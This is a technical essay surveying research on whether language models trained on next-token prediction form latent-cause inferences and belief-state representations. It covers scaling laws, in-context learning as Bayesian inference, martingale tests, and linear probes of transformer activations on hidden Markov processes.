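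*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponents of learning curves from two measurements of the text: how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The predictions closely matched the curves of transformers trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. So we can predict how fast the loss falls without considering whether the networks reason. This doesn't rule out reasoning, which may be how the networks use distant context.

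Some of the late improvement may not come from new knowledge. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), Yizhou Liu attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which occurs because a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Wider networks have less interference. He attributes another part to errors that additional layers average out, and a third to how slowly the predicted probabilities approach near certainty. If he is right, a larger network could have a lower loss because it represents the same things more cleanly.

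Analyses of individual tokens could help settle this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens into six groups by how uncertain a separate model was about them, then measured how much copies of each Pythia model with different random seeds disagreed on each group. Disagreement shrank quickly with model size on the easy tokens and slowly on the uncertain ones, so uncertain tokens made up a growing share of the disagreement. This fits Gwern's claim that what remains is hard. But a model is uncertain both at the start of an unfamiliar surname and just before the detective names the culprit, and a measure of uncertainty doesn't distinguish the two cases.

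### People are worse at the game

Later evidence goes against Gwern's third premise. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with models on the same web text. People guessed the next token correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely, and the researchers estimated a loss from their answers. In both experiments, people did worse than even small versions of GPT-3.

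The participants knew that ice cream freezes in a freezer and that the dead stay dead, so knowing such things isn't enough for a low loss. The small models presumably had a lower loss because their probabilities for thousands of ordinary words and phrases were more accurate. A model can therefore have a lower average loss than people while making mistakes that no person would make.

The figure of 0.7 bits per character comes from slower and more careful guessing, so people may be better at prediction than the 2022 experiments suggest. But models have now gone below that figure too, at least on some texts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base, a publicly available model, on educational web pages with no more than 512 bytes of context. The comparison is loose because the texts differ and the model may have seen some of the pages in training. Gwern asked how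 anyone could deny full understanding to a model that had a loss below 0.7 and predicted every kind of text as well as a person does. Even with a loose comparison, the low average loss alone no longer seems a good reason to grant full understanding, so his argument depends on the model matching people on every kind of text.

### The same loss with different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Hong Liu and colleagues tested whether models with the same loss have the same abilities. They used simplified datasets, for which they could find the lowest possible loss and train models to reach it. Models with this loss still performed differently on other tasks, and their performance could change with model size, the training algorithm or further training after the loss had stopped falling. Those in flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect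 the loss, did better.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which have equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s and no *a* after a *b*. When given openings such as "abaa", which already break the second rule, the network still balanced the letters 43.7 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained two other networks, one with an additional signal that encouraged balancing after such openings and one with a signal that discouraged it. All three networks had the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates, because such openings never occur in the data and so don't affect the loss.

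Reizinger and colleagues also proved a version for contexts that occur, but rarely. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with an idealised source whose exact probabilities provide this ability, given enough examples. For any positive excess loss, however small, they construct a predictor that stays within it but fails to learn from a sufficiently long prompt. The construction works because such prompts have very low probability.

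These results show what is possible, but ordinary training may produce more regular behaviour. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a range of tasks when their losses were equal. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold. Their models had similar designs and training data, so a given loss probably reflected a similar mixture of abilities in each. That inference wouldn't hold for a model that reached the same loss in a different way.

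Very small changes in loss can also accompany large changes in ability. A comment on the post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cites a 2020 study of generative models in which performance on other tasks, such as classification, kept improving while the loss levelled off near its fitted constant. Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* considers a 1,000-step process that fails if any step goes wrong. Raising the reliability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the success rate of the whole process from 36.8 to 90.5 per cent. If each step were one token, that improvement would lower the loss by only 0.0009 nats per token.

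The average loss may be too coarse for forecasting a model's abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the average hides changes in the losses of individual tokens, and trains a network to predict scores on other tasks from those losses. The network's forecasts were better than those based on the average alone.

### Two bridges from loss to ability

Two theories try to prove that a lower loss brings greater ability. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora proposed one in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, which deals with tasks such as deciding whether a review is favourable:

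1. Assume that the ideal predictor's next-word probabilities almost solve the task. After "The food was", for instance, a simple rule could compare the probabilities of "delicious" and "bland". More generally, the rule is a weighted sum of the probabilities, with no weight larger than *B*, and its loss on the task is τ.
2. Suppose that contexts like those in the task make up a share γ of all text. If the model's excess loss is ε on average, its excess on those contexts is at most ε/γ.
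3. A small KL divergence means that two sets of probabilities are close. The differences between them, ignoring signs, add up to at most the square root of twice the divergence.
4. The same rule, applied to the model's probabilities, therefore has a loss on the task of at most

$$\tau+B\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

Step 2 is the weakest, because it has to allow for all of the model's excess loss falling on the contexts that matter. If *B* is 1 and those contexts make up a thousandth of all text, the excess loss must be at most 0.000005 nats per token to guarantee that the task loss rises by no more than 0.1. Models with a much larger excess do classify reviews well, so the theorem explains little of their success. The theorem also doesn't require a world model, since the rule needs only the right probabilities for a few words.

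In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal imagine that each piece of text calls for several skills, drawn at random from a large collection, and comes with questions that test whether a reader has understood it. They assume that a model's average loss on these questions is close to its excess loss on the text, so a model with low excess loss fails on few texts.

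Because the skills are mixed at random, a model that fails on few texts can lack only a few skills. Suppose each text needs eight skills, and a model that lacks any of them fails. If it fails on 5 per cent of texts, it can lack only about 0.6 per cent of the skills. Arora and Goyal extend this reasoning to combinations of skills, and conclude that a model gets better at combinations as it gets better at the individual skills. This would explain how a model could handle combinations that it had rarely or never seen in training.

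The random mixing is doubtful, because texts that need one advanced mathematical skill usually need others, so a model's failures could be concentrated in those texts. The assumption that links the questions to the excess loss is even more doubtful, because it requires questions about understanding to account for nearly all of the excess, but some of it comes from rare names, imprecise word frequencies and random differences between training runs. A model could reduce all of these without answering any more questions correctly. It could also learn the one-in-a-thousand inference and answer many more questions correctly, but lower its loss by only 0.0013 nats per token.

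## Does prediction require inferring what kind of document this is?

The kind of document affects almost every word, so inferring it can lower a model's average loss much more than an inference that matters for only one token in a thousand. Contracts, recipes and love letters differ in vocabulary and in what tends to come next, and so do texts by different authors. Document type and author are latent causes that a predictor can use throughout the text.

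### An average over document types

Suppose each document belongs to one of several types, and type *z* makes up a share *P*(*z*) of the collection. As with possible worlds, the probability of a text is an average over the types. By the chain rule, the probability of the next token is then

$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{\sum_z P(z)\,P(x_{1:n}\mid z)\,P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n},z)}{P(x_{1:n})}=\sum_z P(z\mid x_{1:n})\,P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n},z).$$

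The ideal prediction is therefore a weighted average of the predictions that would be right for each type of document. Each type's weight is its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the text so far. Each new token multiplies the odds between two types by the ratio of the token's probabilities under those types.

For example, suppose 90% of documents are user manuals and the rest are contracts. Where "shall" or "must" would fit, contracts use "shall" 75% of the time and manuals use it 25% of the time, regardless of which word they used earlier. Each "shall" then triples the odds that the document is a contract, and each "must" divides those odds by three.

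| Number of "shall"s minus number of "must"s | Odds of contract to manual | Probability that the next choice is "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 0.73 |

A predictor that always gives "shall" a probability of 0.30 has an average loss of 0.611 nats per choice. One given the document's type from the start has an average loss of 0.562. Over a hundred choices, the difference is 4.9 nats. The ideal predictor must infer the type from the text, but this adds at most 0.33 nats to its expected total loss, however long the document is, because 0.33 nats is the entropy of the type.

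So a predictor with an excess loss of less than about 0.045 nats per choice can't be ignoring the evidence about the type. This applies to near-ideal predictors as well as ideal ones, which the arguments about plots and alibis could not show. But it constrains only the predictor's behaviour. The odds depend only on the count in the first column, so a program could store that count, look up the matching entry in the third column and predict perfectly.

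### Learning a task from a prompt

The same average may explain in-context learning. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the model infers a shared pattern from the examples, just as it would infer the pattern of an ordinary document.

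In one theory, every training document has a hidden concept, which sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the document. The training distribution is a mixture of these models, so an ideal predictor has to infer the concept from the text.

Prompts are harder than ordinary documents because they join unrelated examples. A biography usually gives a name, a nationality and then an occupation, but in the prompt a new name comes straight after the nationality. These joins are improbable under the training distribution and could point to the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the evidence within an example of *k* tokens with the most that the joins can mislead. The right concept θ\* is distinguishable if, for every other concept θ,

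$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up the average difference between the two concepts' predictions at each token of the example. The terms on the right bound the errors from the unusual start of each example and from the separator between examples. If the left side is 3 nats and the right side is 2, each example adds at least 1 nat of evidence on average. Ten examples then multiply the odds in favour of the correct concept by about 22,000.

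Under this condition, Xie and colleagues prove that as the number of examples grows, the ideal predictor's most likely answer becomes the best possible answer. If a wrong concept fails the condition, its predictions must be fairly close to the right ones. With some further assumptions, the upper bound on the resulting error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples. The questions in the prompt therefore provide evidence, as does their pairing with answers.

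The theorem assumes that the predictor matches the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those in training. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on about ten million tokens generated from five concepts. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. They failed when the training data came from only one concept or had random transitions, and when the prompts came from new concepts.

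The networks' losses did not fully determine this ability. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a validation loss of 1.33, but answered 81 and 85 per cent of the prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96 per cent correctly. Reizinger and colleagues used the same mixture to construct their near-ideal predictor that fails to learn from long, rare prompts.

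### Why text gets easier as it goes on

In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of rare prompts by considering only text from the training distribution. They define in-context learning as a fall in loss as the context grows. If a source has the same statistics at every position, the ideal predictor's average loss never rises with more context. A network whose average loss is close to the ideal predictor's at every position must therefore improve by nearly the same amount.

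This is true of any source with memory, including the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. The more interesting sources are non-ergodic, which means different documents can have permanently different statistics. In one example from Riechers and colleagues, half of the documents mention only Mr. Dursley, from the Harry Potter books, and the other half only Mr. Wonka, from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Either name is equally likely to appear first in a document, but once one has appeared, every later mention is of the same name.

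A transformer can solve this with an induction head, a component that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After a second "Mr.", copying gives the same name as inferring which book this is. The two methods would differ only on a document outside the training distribution. If "Mr. Jones" appeared, copying would predict "Jones" after the next "Mr.", while inference limited to the two books could not.

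Some differences between documents take longer to infer. In another experiment, each document recorded tosses of one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with evenly spaced biases. With many coins in the bag, the average uncertainty after ℓ tosses exceeds its final level by about 1/(2ℓ) nats, which is 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.0025 after 200. The losses of trained transformers came close to the theoretical curves.

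An ideal predictor can get worse on a particular kind of document before it gets better. Suppose the bag contains three coins, which land heads 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time. Before any tosses, the ideal predictor assigns heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct for the fair coin. After one head, that probability rises to 0.583, and the predictor's expected loss on the fair coin rises from 0.693 to 0.707 nats. How fast a model adapts to one kind of text therefore depends on what else was in its training data.

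### Predictions that ignore order

So far, the latent cause has been an assumption about the source. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti starts from the predictions instead. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability, as with tosses of a coin of unknown bias. De Finetti proved that the probabilities of any infinite exchangeable sequence have the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

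The tokens are distributed as if something had first chosen a hidden θ and then drawn each token independently, given θ. Predicting the next token is then equivalent to updating a distribution over θ. This result requires that the sequence can be extended without limit. The order of cards in a shuffled pack is exchangeable, but a card that has been drawn can't appear again, so the draws aren't a mixture of independent ones.

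Predictions can have the form of an average over latent causes even if the predictor never computes that average. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After *h* heads in *n* tosses of a coin, the rule gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. This is exactly the Bayesian prediction if all biases were equally likely at the start, but a program can compute it with two counters and a division, without storing a distribution over biases.

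Word order matters much less to a document's topic than to language in general. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, therefore looked for topics inside language models. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model in which each topic is a distribution over words and each document mixes topics in its own proportions. They trained a small transformer on artificial documents generated by LDA, with five topics and no meaningful word order, then used a linear probe to estimate each document's topic proportions from the transformer's activations. The probe identified the main topic in 83 per cent of documents, compared with 87 per cent for LDA itself.

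A network trained only to assign each word a vector and infer the topics from those vectors reached 86 per cent, so identifying topics here took little more than counting words. But probes worked well on the transformer only when it had been trained on documents from the same topic model as the test documents. This suggests that the transformer had learned something about those particular topics by predicting the documents, and that the probe alone had not supplied this information.

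Nobody knows the true topics of natural text, so Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the topics found by LDA, a topic model, from language models' activations. On Wikipedia articles with 20 topics, they recovered the main topic 88.5 per cent of the time from the best language model. They recovered it 58 per cent of the time from an untrained GPT-2, so much of the information was available from the words without training. On informal newsgroup posts, the best figure was 63 per cent, against 27 per cent for the untrained network. The activations therefore contain topic information, but the researchers did not alter that information to test whether the predictions would change.

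### A test that language models fail

Exchangeability makes a prediction that researchers can test without looking inside a model. Suppose Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.6 after five heads in eight tosses. If the next toss is heads, the probability rises to 7/11, and if it is tails, it falls to 6/11. The average is

$$0.6\times\frac{7}{11}+0.4\times\frac{6}{11}=0.6.$$

Sampling the next toss from a predictor's own probabilities adds no information about the coin, so its predictions for later tosses should stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property.

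*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this with models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When given 50 random binary outcomes and asked to generate 25 more, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three probabilities tested. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other tests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diseases in words.

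Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 patients and uses a language model to simulate 50 more. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, the made-up data could change the company's decision.

Small errors add up over a long series, so Falck and colleagues concentrate on short ones and remove outliers.

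More fundamentally, the property applies only if the predictor treats the data as exchangeable. Someone who finds 0 1 0 1 0 1 in a book would reasonably suspect an alternating pattern, and a model of human writing should give some weight to documents in which order matters. A predictor can average over such documents perfectly and still fail the test. The failures therefore show that the models don't behave like a Bayesian statistician who knows the outcomes are independent draws, but they don't refute the mixture identity, which makes no assumption about order.

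### How much does the failure cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian on exchangeable data, but measure the difference in terms of loss. If a Bayesian predictor describes the source, it is the ideal predictor, so a model's departure from it can be measured as the model's excess loss, summed over all predictions.

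They then separate out the loss due to the order of the examples. Suppose the correct probability is 0.6, and a model predicts 0.7 when the examples come in one order and 0.5 when they come in the other. The average of the two predictions is exactly 0.6, so it has no excess loss. Picking one order at random gives an average excess loss of 0.021 nats, all of it due to order.

With 256 examples of binary outcomes, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. Much of the sensitivity to order came from how transformers represent positions. When the researchers restarted the position numbers for each example in the 7-billion-parameter model, its predictions varied about 21 times less between orders,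 but its loss rose by 0.02 nats.

With 256 examples, almost any sensible way of counting gives nearly the Bayesian answer, so Chlon and colleagues also tested shorter prompts. After four examples with four possible symbols, the models were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies, which give unseen symbols a probability of zero. But they were about equally close to a rule that adds one to each count. That rule is also Bayesian, with a different starting distribution, so the comparison can't show whether the models were doing inference or applying a good counting rule.

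Intervening on the activations gives more direct evidence of what the network uses. Chlon and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different counts and copied a small part of the activations from one run into the other. This restored 85 to 88 per cent of the difference between the scores of the possible answers, while copying random directions of the same size restored none. The network therefore uses information about the counts to predict. It needs only that information, as with the tally of "shall" and "must". The researchers say that their results don't show that transformers hold literal posterior distributions.

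Their reply is convincing for predicting real data, where each real outcome corrects the model before the next prediction. It helps the drug company less, because a small error in one prediction changes the simulated patient on which the next prediction is based. The losses on real data don't measure how far the simulation will drift as a result.

### Hidden Markov models the network has never seen

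Large language models can infer more than a single frequency from a prompt. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated sequences in 234 settings, with up to 64 hidden states, and gave them to Qwen and Llama models without further training. To predict these sequences well, a Bayesian would have to infer both the rules of the process and its current state.

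When the process had little randomness and its past states soon stopped affecting it, the models' accuracy approached that of an algorithm with the true rules. Their probabilities also approached the true ones, so they were doing more than picking the most likely symbol. They generally did better than standard methods for fitting hidden Markov models to data. The small networks of Xie and colleagues had failed on new concepts, so these models may have learned a more general method from training on a much wider variety of text.

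That method need not involve hidden states. Dai and colleagues found that when the influence of a process's past fades quickly, a predictor given the true rules but only the latest symbol did nearly as well as one given the whole history. The language models took much longer to approach the best accuracy when the process had a longer memory, which is where tracking the state would help most. Dai and colleagues conjecture that the models do something like spectral learning, which estimates one matrix for each visible symbol from the statistics of short sequences and multiplies the matrices to make predictions. This technique keeps a running summary of the past but never recovers the transition probabilities between the hidden states.

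### What the probabilities reveal about the latent causes

Even exact next-token probabilities don't always determine which document types exist. If each document contains only one choice between "shall" and "must", we can learn only that "shall" appears 30 per cent of the time. A mix of manuals and contracts could produce that figure, but so could a single type of document.

With two choices per document, both are "shall" in 11.25 per cent of documents. This figure rules out a single type, but we would get the same figure if half the documents used "shall" 45 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent. With three choices, all three are "shall" in 5.6 per cent of documents in the original collection and 4.7 per cent in the alternative. If we know there are two types and choices within a document are independent, three choices are enough to determine the types and their shares. In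 general, *K* such types require 2*K* − 1 choices.

The types are then identifiable up to relabelling, since the probabilities don't determine which one to call "contract". A continuous latent cause, such as the bias of a coin, is identifiable only up to an invertible transformation. A predictor could store the bias, its square or its logarithm and make the same predictions.

This argument relies heavily on the assumption that words are independent within a type. Without some such restriction, we could treat the entire collection as one type whose early words are related to its later ones. For documents of unlimited length whose statistics don't depend on position, a natural restriction is that all long documents of one type must have the same statistics, which makes the division into types unique. This still doesn't divide a type into separate causes. Four types could be two authors who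 each write on two topics, or four unrelated genres, and we couldn't tell which from the probabilities alone.

The vector in a network's last layer is more tightly constrained. In a standard language model, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. If two networks always give the same probabilities, these sums must be equal. If the weights also use every dimension in both networks, each network's final vectors are a linear transformation of the other's, though the earlier layers can differ completely. As Reizinger and colleagues point out, networks that compute the same function with different parameters may also respond differently to further training.

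The last layer only needs to determine the next token's probabilities. If the text so far could come from a contract or a manual, and both would continue with the same word, the layer doesn't need to represent how likely each kind of document is, because a transformer can use the earlier text again when it predicts later tokens.

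## Do trained networks form the states that the theory predicts?

A perfect predictor must distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, but a transformer can do this by rereading its context, without computing a belief state. Only experiments can show whether training produces belief states anyway. In 2024, Shai and colleagues reported the first evidence that it does, in small transformers trained only to predict the next token. Later experiments have examined how such networks compute these states, what form the states take, and whether large language models have them too.

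### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the test uses artificial sequences:

1. Generate sequences from a known hidden Markov model.
2. Train a transformer to predict the next token, without giving it any information about the hidden states.
3. Run it on every possible context and record its activations.
4. Calculate the correct belief state for each context with the updating formula.
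5. Find the linear map that best turns the activations into the beliefs.

If *a* is the list of activations and *b* is the belief state, the map has the form

$$b\approx Wa+c,$$

with the same *W* and *c* for every context. Such a map can rotate, stretch or flatten a pattern but can't bend it. Updating a belief takes multiplication and division of probabilities, so the map can't do the updating itself.

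In the version of Mess3 that Shai and colleagues used, each of the three hidden states has its own letter, A, B or C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of the state it is now in 85 per cent of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5 per cent of the time. An observer who starts with no information would have these beliefs:

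| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief is a point in a flat triangle whose corners represent certainty. The transformer had four layers, with 64 activations at each position in each layer, and a context of ten tokens. There are 59,049 strings of ten letters, and the beliefs they produce form the fractal that the theory predicts. Shai and colleagues found a plane in the last layer's 64-dimensional activation space on which the activations formed almost the same fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02.

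A linear map that combines 64 numbers might produce such a pattern by chance. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the map to a random 20 per cent of the data, and it placed the other 80 per cent about as accurately as the data it was fitted to. They also shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the text. The best map then sent every context to the centre of the triangle. The fit was also poor at the start of training and improved as the loss fell, so the pattern did not come from the network's design alone.

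### Beliefs or next-token probabilities?

Mess3 is a weak test of whether a network stores beliefs about the hidden state or only next-token probabilities. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same formula holds for B and C. A network that stored only the next-token probabilities would therefore contain the same fractal. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear map can tell the two apart for this process.

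Shai and colleagues' second process, Random-Random-XOR, does separate them. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but a step-by-step predictor has to remember the first bit to get the third one right. The process has five hidden states, and an observer who starts at an unknown point can have 36 different beliefs about which one the process is in. Many of these beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit.

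The transformer represented many of these beliefs differently. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between its representations of different belief states with the distances between the true beliefs, and got an R² of 0.95. For the distances between next-token probabilities, R² was 0.31. R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

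However, no single layer contained all the beliefs, and the map worked only when it used the activations of every layer together. This is compatible with the theory, because the last layer needs only the next-token probabilities, and other layers can hold information that matters later. But using every layer makes the result less secure than the one for Mess3, on which Shai and colleagues ran their shuffled and held-out tests. Four layers give the map at least 256 numbers to combine, and this process can produce at most 512 different ten-bit strings.

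Training can preserve a distinction that is irrelevant to the next token, because it minimizes the total loss across all positions and attention lets later positions use activations from earlier ones. Lowering the loss on the third bit can therefore change what the network computes two positions earlier.

The state of a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss provably contains these distinctions. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize the corresponding claim for transformers. They also cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly, but no linear map recovers the beliefs from its activations. So low loss doesn't require a linear representation of beliefs, even though training produced one.

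### How attention approximates an update

Belief updating works through the tokens in order, while an attention layer processes them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a network with a single layer copes with this. They proposed that attention treats each token as separate evidence about the current state and adds up the corrections:

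$$P(\text{state now})+\sum_{s}\Big[P(\text{state now}\mid \text{token } s)-P(\text{state now})\Big].$$

In one of their versions of Mess3, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and emits that state's letter 60 per cent of the time. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. The process may have moved since then, so the correction shrinks to 55 per cent of its size with every further step. For a run of As, the sum and the correct belief in state A are:

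| Letters so far | Sum of separate corrections | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A A A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A repeated indefinitely | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum overstates certainty because it counts each A as if the earlier ones had not already made it likely. After attention, the network's activations formed the fractal that this sum predicts, which looks quite different from the fractal of true beliefs. The feed-forward step, which handles each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the fractal of true beliefs. The attention weights also shrank with distance at the predicted rate.

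The sum can't describe every case. In the original Mess3 process, it would give state A an impossible probability of 1.29 after two As. Piotrowski and colleagues found a close match when each state emitted its own letter 20 to 60 per cent of the time, and growing deviations outside that range.

Their account also correctly predicted when a network would need a second attention head. If the process leaves its state at every step, an A is evidence for state A now but against it one step later. The correction therefore changes sign with each step, but attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head predicted this process poorly, while those with two learned to use one head for positive corrections and the other for negative ones.

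These networks compute approximately the right belief without first computing the earlier beliefs, much as the networks in the ball task combined moves instead of tracking the balls. A high R² alone would not show this, because the sum is often close to the correct belief.

### States that are not beliefs about hidden states

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested two processes like the one Herbert Jaeger found. No finite hidden Markov model can generate either process, but a predictor can track each with a few numbers. A device with one quantum bit of memory can generate the first, Bloch Walk. No finite quantum device can generate the second, Moon, even though its predictive state has only three dimensions.

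The researchers trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on both processes. In every architecture, a linear map recovered the compact state. To check the geometry, they compared the angles between pairs of states in the networks with the angles in theory. R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for transformers and LSTMs. They also tried to recover beliefs for an ordinary approximation of each process based only on the last three tokens, and R² was at most 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. Untrained networks gave poor fits.

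The networks are ordinary programs, and "quantum" describes only the mathematics of the states. If a machine with infinitely many hidden states had produced the Bloch Walk data, the network's compact state would summarise what past tokens imply about future ones, not which state the machine was in. These experiments therefore support the theory of prediction, but they don't show that networks recover the mechanism that generated the data.

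### Several causes at once

A full belief state quickly becomes too large to store. For twenty independent yes-or-no facts, a belief covering every combination of them takes over a million numbers, while separate beliefs about each fact take twenty. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of representation a transformer learns. They ran five small processes in parallel, three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, and turned each combination of their outputs into a single token. The network was trained on these 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start, with no indication that each of the 432 stood for five outputs.

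A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would vary in only 10. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 11 after training. The separate beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. Larger networks, which had more than enough dimensions to represent the joint belief, gave similar results.

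Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information in that experiment, because each token gives evidence about each process independently. The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. An unlikely output from one process now suggests that the whole token is noise, so an observer should also give less weight to what the token implies about the other four processes. Separate beliefs can't represent this dependence. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. So early in training, a network may represent the world as more separable than it is.

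This experiment doesn't test for information beyond the next token, because the belief about each process corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next output. Counting dimensions could also miss weak signals in the remaining 5 per cent of the variation.

Ehrlich and colleagues obtained similar results for agents that respond to each other. After training on the joint behaviour of two agents, a transformer had a separate representation of the belief about each one, and linear maps recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that Bayes' rule requires. The result is stronger evidence than a linear fit because it shows that the network's predictions depend on the representation.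 But the method did not work for every process they tried.

They also hid one agent's actions from the network. An exact predictor then needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because it can no longer keep its beliefs about the agents separate. The trained networks' activations also took up more dimensions, increasing from an average of 16 to 27. Similarly, someone who reads only one side of a correspondence may have to keep track of more than someone who reads both.

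### Large language models

The networks in these experiments were tiny and trained only on the process being studied. Balcells and colleagues instead looked for belief states in six publicly available language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, and gave it no further training. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

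In each model's best layer, linear maps recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations gave a better fit than the exact next-token probabilities, so the activations must have contained information beyond those probabilities. But the fits were also surprisingly good when the researchers replaced the sequences with ones in which each letter depended on at most the letter before it. So some of the high R² must come from how much a linear map can extract from thousands of activations. For most processes, the original sequences still gave a better fit.

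The largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a predictor that used only the last three to five letters, though for one process it matched a predictor that used eleven. Balcells and colleagues found that the activations often contained better predictions than the model's final output.

Inserting a different belief at the last ten positions moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. However, changing a belief usually changes the next-token probabilities it contains, and that change alone could explain the effect. When the researchers changed only the rest of the belief, they could detect the change in later layers, but they have not shown that it affects predictions further ahead.

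Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to use text closer to real writing than long strings of letters from a simple process. A language model wrote ordinary prose while a program pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the program kept the current direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer, with 110 million parameters, on about 100 million tokens of this text.

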